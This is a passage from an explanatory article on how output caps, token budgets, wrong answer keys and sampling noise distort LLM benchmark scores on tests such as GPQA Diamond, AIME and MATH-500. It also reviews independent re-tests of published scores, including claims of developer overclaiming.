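| 16 | 1.5 | 5.8 |

A real gap must be about 1.4 times these values for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With one run per setting, the test would usually miss a real effect of 6 points. With 16 runs, it could detect an effect of about 2 points, but only if the error bars excluded question noise. Excluding it would be right here because every setting used the same model and questions. Epoch AI's reference to the small number of questions suggests that its error bars included question noise, which would hide a 6-point difference even after four runs.

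The 6-point range also exaggerates any effect because it is the difference between the lowest and highest of several averages. Eight single runs with identical settings would typically span about 6 points. The test supports only the conclusion that prompts and temperatures probably did not change this model's score by 10 points or more. According to Epoch AI, developers' published GPQA Diamond scores generally match independent results, which also suggests that prompt wording matters little.

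Larger differences in settings are easy to detect. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for a free testing package, gives GPT-5.1 a score of 65.2% in one run, with a standard error of 3.4 points. Vals AI measured 86.6% for the same model. The 21-point gap is too large to plausibly be noise. A difference in the amount of reasoning is a more likely cause, but the two tests also used different prompts.

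### Leading models and wrong answer keys

An author at Epoch AI calls GPQA "clearly saturated". In Vals AI's final table, from September 2026, 17 models scored between 92.4% and 95.5%, a difference of six questions. The leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, missed nine. At this level, a gap between two models must be roughly 2 to 3 points to exceed the 95% error bar for similar questions, so the table cannot show that the leader is better than the next ten models. More repeats would show more precisely which model does best on these 198 questions, but the result would depend on a handful of them, some of which may have wrong answers in the key.

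Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for such errors in seven benchmarks using the answers of 114 models. Their method first estimates each model's overall ability. Stronger models are normally more likely to choose the answer in the key, so the method flags a question as a possible error when they are less likely to. Across the benchmarks, 81% of the flagged questions had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others, according to reference labels assigned by GPT-5.4.

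The method flagged six of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions it analysed. Land and Bikel did not check whether the answer keys for those six were wrong, because that requires expert knowledge. They treated all GPQA keys as correct when they measured the method's accuracy. A difficult question with a convincing wrong answer could produce the same pattern as a wrong key.

If all six keys were wrong, a model that always gave the true answer would be marked wrong on those six questions in every run, whatever the order of the options. It would score 97.0%, less than a point above the 96.3% that Artificial Analysis measured for GPT-6 Astra. Another model could score higher by choosing the same wrong answers by mistake or by memorising the keys.

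## Experiments that change the output cap

An output cap, like a wrong answer key, can lower a model's score by the same amount however many times an evaluator repeats the test. The cap's effect is easier to measure, because the evaluator can raise the cap and run the test again. Researchers have tried caps from 8 tokens, which removed almost the whole score, to 65,536 tokens, which made almost no difference.

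### How many points a cap costs

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, divide a model's answers into those that finish within the cap and those that do not:

score = share finished × accuracy when finished + share truncated × accuracy when truncated.

Nie and colleagues checked this formula on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model that can answer with or without a chain of reasoning. With reasoning on and a cap of 512 tokens, the model finished 37.4% of its answers. It got 99.0% of the finished answers and 31.8% of the truncated ones right. The formula gives 0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8 = 56.9%, which must match the measured score because the formula only splits a total into two parts. It is useful because it identifies the quantities an evaluator needs to measure. By estimating these from random samples of 50 questions, they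 predicted the full score at different caps with a typical error of 3.5 points.

The truncated answers earned some marks because the marking program searched the unfinished text for a number and, if it found no marked answer, took the last one. Most evaluators give truncated answers zero. In that case the second term disappears, and the number of points lost is

loss = share truncated × share of truncated answers that would have been right.

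Suppose a cap of 16,384 tokens cuts off 20% of a model's answers, and half of those would have been right. If the model gets 90% of its finished answers right, it scores 0.8 × 90, or 72%. Without the cap it would have scored 82%, which is 10 points higher. If the cap cuts off only 5% of the answers and a fifth of those would have been right, the score is 85.5% instead of 86.5%.

An ordinary evaluation does not show how many truncated answers would have been right, but the cap cannot lower the score by more than the truncation rate. A model that scores 72% with 20% of its answers truncated would score between 72% and 92% if it could always finish. If the truncation rate is 1%, the cap can lower the score by at most 1 point.

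More samples do not reduce the loss. In the first case, they would only measure the capped score of 72% more precisely.

### Sweeps of small caps

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with reasoning off and changed only the cap.

| Cap (tokens) | Score (%) | Truncation rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 100.0 |
| 128 | 4.9 | 99.1 |
| 256 | 51.6 | 59.2 |
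| 512 | 92.0 | 3.0 |
| 1,024 | 93.2 | 0.2 |

Almost all of the rise in score came between caps of 128 and 512 tokens. At 512 tokens the truncation rate was 3.0%, so a higher cap could add at most 3.0 points, and doubling the cap added 1.1. When Verma raised the cap to 4,096 tokens in a second sweep, the score stayed at about 93.2% and the average answer grew only from 290 to 293 tokens, because most answers already ended before reaching the cap. A generous cap therefore adds few tokens on a test like this one.

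A cap that is adequate with one prompt may be too low with another. Like Verma, Nie and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with reasoning off and a cap of 256 tokens, but the model scored 87.5% in their test and 51.6% in Verma's. The cap cut off 11% of the answers in their test and 59% in Verma's. With a higher cap, answers averaged about 150 tokens in their test and 290 in Verma's, probably because the prompts differed.

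Reasoning makes answers longer, so a low cap can make reasoning look harmful. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B with reasoning on scored 18.0% at a cap of 256 tokens and 56.9% at 512, far below its 87.5% and 93.1% with reasoning off. The two modes scored the same only at a cap of 2,048 tokens. On the harder problems of MATH-500, the model still scored lower with reasoning on at that cap, at 54.8% against 68.4% with it off.

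Nie and colleagues found that, at a cap of 512 tokens, reasoning lowered scores by 36 points for an 8B model, 78 for a 9B model and 77 for a 27B model. They concluded that the penalty grows with model size, but the difference between model families explains the results better. The 8B model belongs to the Qwen3 family and the other two to the newer Qwen3.5 family. The penalty more than doubled between 8B and 9B, then stayed level between 9B and 27B. The newer models wrote longer chains of reasoning. The 27B model finished only 0.7% of its answers within 512 tokens, compared with 37.4% for the 8B model.

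An output cap can lower scores even on very easy questions. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 14 kinds of basic task, such as adding and sorting numbers. Accuracy with reasoning fell from 72% to 44% under a limit of 1,024 tokens. One reasoning model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about 6,800 tokens per answer on these tasks when the cap was high enough. Phi-4, a model of the same size without reasoning training, wrote about 380.

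A reply can also reach the cap after the model has found the right answer. *DoubtLess* (Luo and Chen, 2026) gives an example from the first problem of AIME 2025. Qwen3-32B stated the correct answer, 70, after about 1,000 tokens of reasoning, then spent another 2,400 tokens looking for cases it had missed, often repeating the same check. Under a cap of 2,048 tokens, the reply would have scored zero. Across the study's benchmarks, between 32% and 69% of the reasoning in the model's correct replies came after the right answer first appeared.

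Some methods recover part of this loss by reserving tokens for the answer. Nie and colleagues gave the model its unfinished reasoning and a separate token allowance for writing an answer. Combined with a quick first attempt without reasoning, this raised the MATH-500 score from 71.0% to 74.0% with 4,096 tokens for reasoning, a gain within the error bar. Luo and Chen tested a method that stops the reasoning once the answer looks settled or the model has used 80% of its token allowance, whichever comes first. It helped most in a coding test where the model had often spent its whole allowance on reasoning and written no program, raising the pass rate by 4.5 points from 88.4%. A score from either method measures the model together with the added procedure, so it is not comparable with an ordinary capped score.

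Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the cap experiment with three small reasoning models on three mathematics tests. As they lowered the cap, scores fell, especially on problems with long solutions. The size of the drop varied between models.

### Rankings that change with the cap

The same cap can change the ranking of models if it lowers some models' scores more than others'. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four open models at seven caps from 64 to 4,096 tokens, using a temperature of 0 and counting truncated answers as wrong. The table gives the two best models at some of these caps, with their scores in percent.

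| Test | Cap | First | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | Llama 3.3 70B, 62.4 | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.6 |
| GSM8K | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9 | Qwen3 32B, 91.7 |
| MATH-500 | 1,024 | Llama 3.3 70B, 63.3 | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.2 |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8 | Llama 3.3 70B, 67.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 512 | Llama 3 8B, 21.2 | Llama 3.3 70B, 13.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 1,024 | Llama 3.3 70B, 40.9 | GPT-OSS 20B, 27.8 |
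| GPQA Diamond | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0 | Llama 3.3 70B, 50.0 |

The leading model changed on all three tests. On MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, the earlier leads were statistically significant but the final ones were not. On GPQA Diamond, the smallest model came first at a cap of 512 tokens with 21.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The ranking at that cap mostly reflects which model gives its answer letter in the fewest tokens.

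The truncation rates suggest how the ranking might change with a higher cap. At 4,096 tokens on GPQA Diamond, only 0.5% of Llama 3.3 70B's answers were truncated, so a higher cap could add at most half a percentage point to its score of 50.0%. Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, had 59.7% of its answers truncated and could gain far more. Luo and Chen measured a score of 68.7% for Qwen3 32B with a cap of 24,576 tokens.

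Guedes de Souza and Panisson also found that models answered 3.6% to 25.8% of questions correctly at one cap and wrongly at a higher one, depending on the model and test. They attribute this to overthinking, in which a model reasons its way out of a correct answer. A more likely cause is that replies can vary between runs, even at temperature 0, because a cap does not affect what the model writes before reaching it. Without that variation, a reply that finishes within 1,024 tokens at temperature 0 should be the same under a cap of 4,096, unless the prompt mentions the cap. Yet when they left out truncated replies, the highest rate was still 19.1%. In Verma's test, raising the cap from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed only seven of 1,319 answers.

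Caps can also distort comparisons between large and small models. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compares small models trained to reason briefly with leading models on a budget of about 2,000 tokens. On AIME 2025, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 10.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 20.0% and Kimi K2 scored 0%. Kimi's replies averaged 2,048 tokens, which suggests that every reply reached the limit. One of the trained models, with 8 billion parameters, scored 30.0% using an average of 1,945 tokens.

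Zeng and colleagues describe this as a comparison at matched reasoning lengths, but only the average lengths matched. The small models had a cap of 8,192 tokens, so they could write a long answer to a hard problem and make up for it with short answers to easy ones, which the leading models could not do. The result shows that the trained models use tokens efficiently, not that they are better at mathematics than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

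The cap may also have affected the comparison between the small models before and after training. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 7,737 tokens per AIME answer under a cap of 8,192, so many of its answers must have been truncated. One version of the training cut the average length to 3,276 tokens and raised the average score over four mathematics tests from 61.9% to 68.3%. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that shorter reasoning makes a model more likely to finish, so part of the gain could disappear under a higher cap.

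### Scoring only the finished answers

An evaluator might try to remove the effect of a cap by leaving truncated answers out of the score. In the first worked case, this would give 90%, the accuracy on finished answers. The model would score 82% if it could always finish, so the reported score would be 8 points too high instead of 10 points too low.

Scoring only the finished answers gives too high a score because hard questions tend to need long answers, so the finished answers come mostly from easier questions. In Nie and colleagues' test, Qwen3-8B finished only 37.4% of its answers at a cap of 512 tokens, but got 99.0% of those right. At 2,048 tokens, it finished many more, and its overall score was about 93%.

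Guedes de Souza and Panisson made a stricter comparison using only the questions that all four models had finished. On MATH-500 at a cap of 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B led on the full test with about 71%, but Qwen3 32B led on the shared questions with 86.7%. The researchers conclude that GPT-OSS led on the full test because it finished more often, not because it reasoned better. They consider both rankings legitimate, since the full-test ranking measures success within a token budget and the shared-question ranking measures success with enough tokens.

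However, the second ranking is an imperfect measure of how well the models do with enough tokens, because the questions left in it depend largely on which model had the most truncated answers. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3 32B finished about 80 of the 198 questions, and all four models finished 71. The shared questions were therefore nearly all the ones Qwen could answer briefly, and these were probably easier for it than the rest. They were easier for GPT-OSS too, which scored 85.9% on them and 51.0% on the full test. Qwen's lead on the shared MATH-500 questions may also come from this selection. A test with a higher cap would show whether Qwen does better when it has enough tokens.

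### How often large caps cut off answers

Most evaluations of reasoning models use caps far above 4,096 tokens, which make truncation less common but do not always eliminate it. Luo and Chen ran Qwen3-32B three times on each of several benchmarks, reported how often its reasoning reached the cap, and counted those runs as wrong.

| Test | Cap | Average reasoning tokens | Runs that reached the cap (%) | Score (%) |
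|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 32,768 | 12,152 | 3 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 32,768 | 15,606 | 13 | 72.2 |
| AIME 2026 | 32,768 | 13,543 | 9 | 68.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24,576 | 7,354 | 0.3 | 68.7 |

The cap hardly matters on GPQA Diamond, where about two of 594 answers reached it. On AIME 2025, 12 of 90 answers reached a higher cap, so the model's score with no cap could be from 72% to 86%. The other 78 answers averaged about 13,000 tokens, so a cap of 16,384 would probably cut off some of them too.

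Another experiment by Luo and Chen suggests that most of the 12 truncated answers might have been wrong even without the cap. Their method shortens reasoning by making the model less likely to start another round of checking. On AIME 2025, it reduced the share of answers that reached the cap from 13% to 1%, but the score stayed at 72.2%. Reversing the method to lengthen the reasoning raised the share to 21%, and the score was 73.3%. If most truncated answers had been on their way to a correct result, the score should have risen when fewer answers reached the cap and fallen when more did.

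This evidence is weak because, with three runs of 30 problems, the difference between two scores has an error bar of about ±9 points. The method also changes the reasoning, so it could have prevented some truncations while introducing new errors. The results are therefore evidence only against a very large loss in score.

A more direct way to compare caps is to run the test once with a very high cap and work out which answers a lower one would have cut off. This works because a cap has no effect on a reply until the reply reaches it. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026) did this for MATH-500 with three models, 30 samples per problem and a cap of 65,536 tokens. Nvidia's reasoning models Nemotron Nano 9B and Nemotron Super 49B both scored 96.1%, and Llama 3.3 70B, which has no reasoning mode, scored 76.2%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that each model would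 have lost under a lower cap.

| Model | 8,192 tokens | 16,384 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 4.64 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Nemotron Super 49B | 7.33 | 1.19 | 0.03 |

A cap of 16,384 tokens would have lowered the reasoning models' scores by about a point or less, and a cap of 32,768 would have lowered them by almost nothing. At 8,192 tokens, Nano would have scored almost 3 points higher than Super, although the two models tie with enough tokens.

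Chen's figures also show that answers truncated at a higher cap are less likely to have been right if allowed to finish. Half of Super's wrong answers were no longer than 12,265 tokens, so at most half, or about 2% of all its answers, could have been longer than 16,384 tokens. A cap at that length would also have cut off correct answers making up about 1.2% of all answers, so more than a third of the truncated answers would have been right. A cap at 32,768 tokens would have cut off five correct answers and at least the 16 that went on to reach 65,536 tokens, so less than a quarter would have been right.

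One reason is that wrong answers tend to be longer. Nano's median wrong answer had 9,924 tokens, and its median correct answer had 1,833. Hochlehnert and colleagues found the same pattern on six mathematics tests. Answers close to their limit of about 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong, as expected when many are incomplete. But even among finished answers, longer ones were more often wrong. The pattern was clearest above 10,000 tokens.

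Few published experiments compare caps of 16,384 and 32,768 tokens, and Chen's results do not apply directly to AIME. The two Nemotron models' median answer on MATH-500 was only about 2,000 tokens long, whereas Qwen3-32B averaged 12,000 to 16,000 tokens on the AIME tests, and some models that Vals AI tested on AIME wrote even more. For models that write such long answers, a 16,384-token cap is therefore likely to lower AIME scores by much more than a point. The loss should be smaller for most models on GPQA Diamond because their answers are shorter.

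### Replies that never end

Raising the cap does not eliminate truncation, because some replies would never end. In Chen's study, 31 of 45,000 answers reached 65,536 tokens. In 25 of them, the last 4,096 tokens were a single block of text repeated exactly, and in four of those 25 the block was one token long. Epoch AI calls such replies "doom loops" and saw them occasionally in its own tests.

A reply that never stops looping gets no credit under any cap, so truncating it does not lower the score. The remaining six replies also had very repetitive endings, though they did not repeat exactly. Chen's results therefore give little evidence that a limit above 65,536 tokens would have raised these models' scores on MATH-500.

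Loops can make a run take much longer when the cap is high. Llama 3.3 70B completed 14,989 of its 15,000 answers in 31 minutes, and the last 11 took another 40 minutes. Chen had also planned to test a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which reached the cap in two of eight trial requests. In the full run, it completed 4,354 answers within 12 minutes and then slowed to about one a minute. Chen stopped the run after three hours because the rest would have taken several days. Loops are a likely cause, but Chen did not inspect those replies to confirm it.

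An evaluator can check truncated replies for repetition before deciding whether to raise a cap. In Chen's data, when either of the two reasoning models ended a reply normally, the ending was never as repetitive as in the replies that reached the cap. A higher cap will only make the test slower if the truncated replies are all loops, but it may raise the score if the cap cut off reasoning that was still progressing.

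### Limits set by providers

The cap an evaluator requests is not always the one that applies. Many evaluators use open models through providers, companies that run the models on their own servers. Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, averaging four runs for each, and found that the choice of provider affected every model's score.

Some of these differences came from truncation. SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras cut off replies at a lower limit than they advertised, even when Epoch AI's request set a higher one. Other providers, including AtlasCloud and Mancer, sometimes returned empty or incomplete replies that had not reached the cap. More runs through the same provider would not reveal the problem, because each run would have the same fault.

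Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper evaluation on GPQA Diamond, so it excluded providers with lower limits, such as Novita, when it tested that model. Qwen3-32B almost never reached 24,576 tokens on the same questions, so a cap that suits one model may be too low for another on the same benchmark.

Time limits can have the same effect as a cap. Epoch AI's software stopped waiting for a reply after ten minutes by default, and a few replies took longer. Ten minutes is enough for 30,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second, but only 12,000 at 20 tokens per second. A model on a slow server can therefore lose answers it would have completed on a fast one. In this experiment, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and scored those that still failed as wrong. For its published results, it normally makes sure that no request errors remain.

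### Token budgets for agents

A model working as an agent takes many steps on one task, such as reading files, running programs and correcting its own mistakes. Evaluators limit the total number of tokens for the whole task, and this budget is much larger than the cap on a single answer. An agent that uses up its budget before finishing usually fails, just as a truncated answer does.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25% on two sets of software tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, raising it from 1 million to 5 million improved performance by about 22%. Terminal-Bench scores were still rising at more than ten times the budget that public evaluations typically report. In other tests, the latest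 models kept improving with budgets above 100 million tokens.

AISI plots the share of tasks a model has solved against the tokens it has used so far. As in Chen's study, one long run shows the score at every smaller budget. The curve can never fall, so the useful information is how steeply it rises and where it levels off. If it is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is a lower limit on what the model could do with more tokens.

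A small budget can also make progress between model generations look slower than it is. AISI and the security company Irregular gave older and newer models increasing budgets on a set of private cybersecurity tasks. AISI measured the budget in tokens and Irregular in turns. Both generations improved, but the newer models kept gaining at large budgets while the older ones gained less. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, AISI found the same tendency in a study of seven benchmarks and concluded that fixed budgets systematically underestimate what agents can do.

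AISI also found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. A fixed budget is therefore most likely to run out on the longest tasks, which are often the ones evaluators most want to know about. On AIME and GPQA Diamond, by comparison, a generous cap for a single answer is tens of thousands of tokens, and most models finish well below it.

The computer on which an agent works can also limit its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a statistically significant difference of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least machine resources. According to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), Anthropic compared six setups. Giving the agent up to three times a task's specified resources mainly prevented failures unrelated to the model. Above that level, the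 extra resources helped the agent solve tasks it could not solve before.

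## Re-evaluations of published scores

Reports on new models usually compare them with rivals, but the scores often come from different tests. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Only eight re-ran the rival models under one setup, and 22 copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports. A gap between copied scores may come from the models, the settings or noise. Outside researchers have tried to find out which by re-running published models under the same settings.

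### Ten runs for every model

In 2025 several teams further trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models, with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine of the resulting models, along with models from other families. They ran each model ten times on AIME with the same software and type of hardware, using the best temperature and top-p they found for it. They capped outputs at 32,768 tokens, except for models built on Qwen2.5-Math, which they capped at 4,096.

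The developers of OpenRS, a group of three such models, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME and two other mathematics tests. The re-test found no statistically significant gain for any of the three. It did confirm the gain of another model, DeepScaleR.

The published table is enough to check both results. On AIME 2024, the original model scored 28.7 ± 4.8 and DeepScaleR scored 37.0 ± 6.6, where ± is the standard deviation across ten runs. Dividing by √10 gives standard errors of 1.5 and 2.1 points for the two averages. The standard error of the difference is √(1.5² + 2.1²), or 2.6 points, so DeepScaleR's lead of 8.3 points is about 3.2 standard errors. Open-RS3 scored 29.7 ± 4.6, and its lead of 1.0 point over the original model is about 0.5 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

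The table below shows the same calculation for seven models and both years. It leaves out two models that their developers had trained mainly to write shorter answers.

| Model | Gain on AIME 2024 (points) | In standard errors | Gain on AIME 2025 (points) | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 | 3.2 | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| FastCuRL | 7.6 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| STILL-3 | 6.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
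| II-Thought | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Open-RS2 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

With ten runs per model, a single comparison between two models must show a difference of about 2.1 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. Testing seven models raises that threshold to about 3. STILL-3's gain on AIME 2024 and FastCuRL's on AIME 2025 pass the first threshold but not the second. Hochlehnert and colleagues' conclusion that these gains are not significant is therefore reasonable, but it depends on using the stricter threshold.

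The opening chart in the same paper makes the new methods look weaker. It shows the new models' ten-run averages inside the range of the original model's single runs, and its caption concludes that the new methods do not significantly outperform the original. But an average of ten runs has less than a third of the noise of a single run, so a score within that range can still be a significant improvement, as DeepScaleR's 37.0% is.

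The common settings do not seem to have been unusually harsh, since the re-test gave the original model 28.7%, close to the 28.9% that DeepSeek published as an average over 64 runs. DeepScaleR's published score was 43.1%, 14.2 points above DeepSeek's figure, but the re-test found a gain of only 8.3 points.

### Whether the gains carry over to new problems

These standard errors cover only sampling noise, so they apply only to these 30 problems. If the lead varied from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 20 points, the choice of problems would contribute a standard error of 3.7 points, and the 8.3-point lead would be only 1.9 combined standard errors.

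DeepScaleR's gain was almost the same on the 30 additional problems in AIME 2025. Under the same assumption, its average gain over all 60 problems is 2.6 standard errors. The size of the 2025 gain is less certain than the table's 8.0 points implies, because a separate comparison in the paper puts it at 4.4 points. Sampling noise could explain the difference.

In that comparison, DeepScaleR's pass@k lead on AIME 2024 shrank from 9.0 points with one attempt to 0.6 with five and 0.2 with ten. The extra training seems mostly to have made the model more reliable on problems that the original model could already solve occasionally. On AIME 2025, DeepScaleR still led by 2.2 points with ten attempts.

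A gain on one test can be much larger than sampling noise and still not carry over to another. LIMR, a model trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 30.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.7% for its starting model, a gain of 6.4 standard errors. On AIME 2025, LIMR scored 7.8% and its starting model 8.7%. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute such results to overfitting, meaning that training improved performance on familiar tests more than on new ones. Other explanations are possible because each year's test has just 30 problems, but more runs on AIME 2024 would only have made the misleading gain look more certain.

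Models trained on worked solutions from stronger models did better. OpenThinker gained 18.2 points over its starting model on AIME 2024 and 18.7 on AIME 2025.

### A second re-test

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compared published scores with their own averages of 32 samples per problem. Three of the models they compared had also been in Hochlehnert and colleagues' study. The table gives the AIME 2024 scores in percent.

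| Model | Published | Hochlehnert and colleagues, 10 runs | Tu and colleagues, 32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

The re-tests differ from each other by 1.2 to 3.2 points, which is within sampling noise, and all six results are below the published scores. STILL-3 scored lower in the second re-test, which is further reason to doubt its gain.

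Open-RS3 has the largest gap, at about 16 points. Its published score of 46.7% is exactly 14 problems out of 30, which suggests a single run. However, Hochlehnert and colleagues list 32 samples per problem for the OpenRS models. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5.5 points, the published score would be 2.8 standard errors above the re-test average. Even the best of 16 runs would typically be only 9 or 10 points above the average, so luck and selection could explain much of the gap but probably not all of it. If the score was an average over 32 samples, sampling noise could explain almost none of the gap.

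Tu and colleagues made 14 such comparisons, covering seven models and six tests. Published scores could be higher or lower than the re-test, even for the same model. Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B's published score was 8.7 points above the re-test on Minerva, a science and mathematics test, but 6.4 points below it on AMC 2023. The re-test scores for AceReason-Nemotron-14B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, whose developers had averaged 64 and 32 samples respectively, were within 1.6 points of the published AIME scores.

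On AIME 2024, however, six of the seven published scores were higher than the re-tests, and the average excess was 5.2 points. On the other tests, only two of seven were higher, and the published scores averaged 0.8 points lower. Developers could produce this pattern without meaning to mislead if they saved several versions of a model during training and released the one that did best on AIME 2024. Tu and colleagues chose widely cited models, though, so the seven may not be typical.

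The researchers name three main sources of the gaps: the number of samples and how they were drawn, changes in prompts and test versions, and the mixing of averages with majority votes or pass@k. They also warn that the gaps combine several of these causes. Polaris-7B shows how difficult the causes are to separate. Its developers and the re-test both averaged 32 samples per problem, but the developers' score was 6.1 points higher. The standard error of that difference is about 1.4 points, so neither the number of samples nor chance is a good explanation, and some other setting must have differed.

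### Starting scores that were too low

A reported gain can also be too large because the score before training is too low. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examines seven popular papers on reinforcement learning. In most of them, the starting model's score was well below the score from its developer or a standardised re-test. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did in those other tests.

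One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500 even when trained with random rewards. The paper's starting score was about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model. If the trained model's score of about 70% is right, the gain from random rewards falls to about 6 points. The gain from correct rewards falls from 28.8 points to about 13.5.

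This calculation assumes that better settings would help only the starting model. They might also raise the trained model's score and leave the gain intact. Testing both models under the same settings would settle this, but the trained models were not available for download. The evidence therefore shows that the published gains are unreliable, but the training may still have had an effect.

Chandak and colleagues suggest several causes, including prompt format, the program that extracts answers, temperature and the output cap. The cap matters because a model that often runs out of tokens can improve its score just by learning to finish sooner. They inferred these causes from the papers' descriptions and did not test them one at a time.

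### The charge of "strategic overclaiming"

Zhu and colleagues make a stronger accusation in their paper's subtitle, *Strategic Overclaiming of LLM Reasoning Capabilities Through Evaluation Design*. They write that developers of models derived from DeepSeek's often claim large improvements, and that these results were hard to reproduce even with the developers' own evaluation code. Some researchers cite the paper under Lin Sun's name because its first version lists Sun as first author.

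The paper re-tests 20 models, 15 of them derived from DeepSeek's. For the derived models, it reports how much scores moved when a setting changed, but does not list the developers' claimed scores alongside its own. On AIME, using a different published version of the problems changed these models' scores by up to 3.8 points, moving the instruction changed them by up to 3.0, and splitting the model across two GPUs changed them by up to 2.2. Part of each change is sampling noise.

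Those settings could turn a small gain into a moderate one, but could not alone produce a gain of 10 to 15 points on AIME. Choosing a favourable seed on AIME, or placing every correct answer first on GPQA Diamond, could have had a larger effect. The experiments show that developers had ways to inflate their scores, but do not show whether any developer used them.

The paper compares DeepSeek's published scores for its four models with re-tested scores. The published scores were mostly lower and never more than 1.1 points higher, so the comparison gives no sign of overclaiming.

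Proving intent would require evidence of how developers chose their settings, such as records that a team tried several and published only the best result. The paper contains none and describes the settings as "frequently overlooked due to their subtlety", which suggests carelessness more than strategy. The tested models also include TinyR1 and Light-R1, which members of the group that wrote the paper helped to build. The other re-tests do not show intent either, but they support the weaker claim that some developers published scores that were too high.

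### Leading developers' scores on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI found much closer agreement when it compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own for the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight developers. The last column of the table gives the smallest gap that would have been significant at the 5% level, calculated from Epoch AI's standard errors.

| Model | Published (%) | Epoch AI (%) | Difference (points) | Smallest significant gap (points) |
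|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 0.4 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 5.3 |

None of the differences is significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. It also found no sign that developers had used majority voting to raise their scores. Majority voting added 9 points to Claude 3 Opus's score in Anthropic's own tests, and a gap that large would have been noticeable here. Voting adds less for stronger models, so the test could fail to detect its use in some cases.

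With standard errors of about 2.7 points, the test generally misses gaps below about 5 points and detects a real gap of that size only about half the time. Most of the standard error probably comes from the choice of questions, which should not count here because both scores come from the same 198 questions. A better test would use only the variation between repeated runs in both scores, but that would require knowing how many runs each developer averaged.

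Averaging the eight differences gives a more sensitive check. The published scores are on average 0.7 points above Epoch AI's, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 2.0, so large inflation across the whole group is unlikely. Mistral had not reported a score for Mistral Large, so its published figure came from another evaluator. The other seven scores average 1.1 points above Epoch AI's, with an interval from 0.2 to 2.1. This suggests that developers' own scores tend to be slightly higher, possibly because developers choose prompts and settings that suit their models.

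Epoch AI included only one model per developer, so the comparison leaves out the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic's published score was 10 points higher than Epoch AI's. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) gives some further support for close agreement, reporting only minor differences between its own scores and published ones on GPQA and two other multiple-choice tests.

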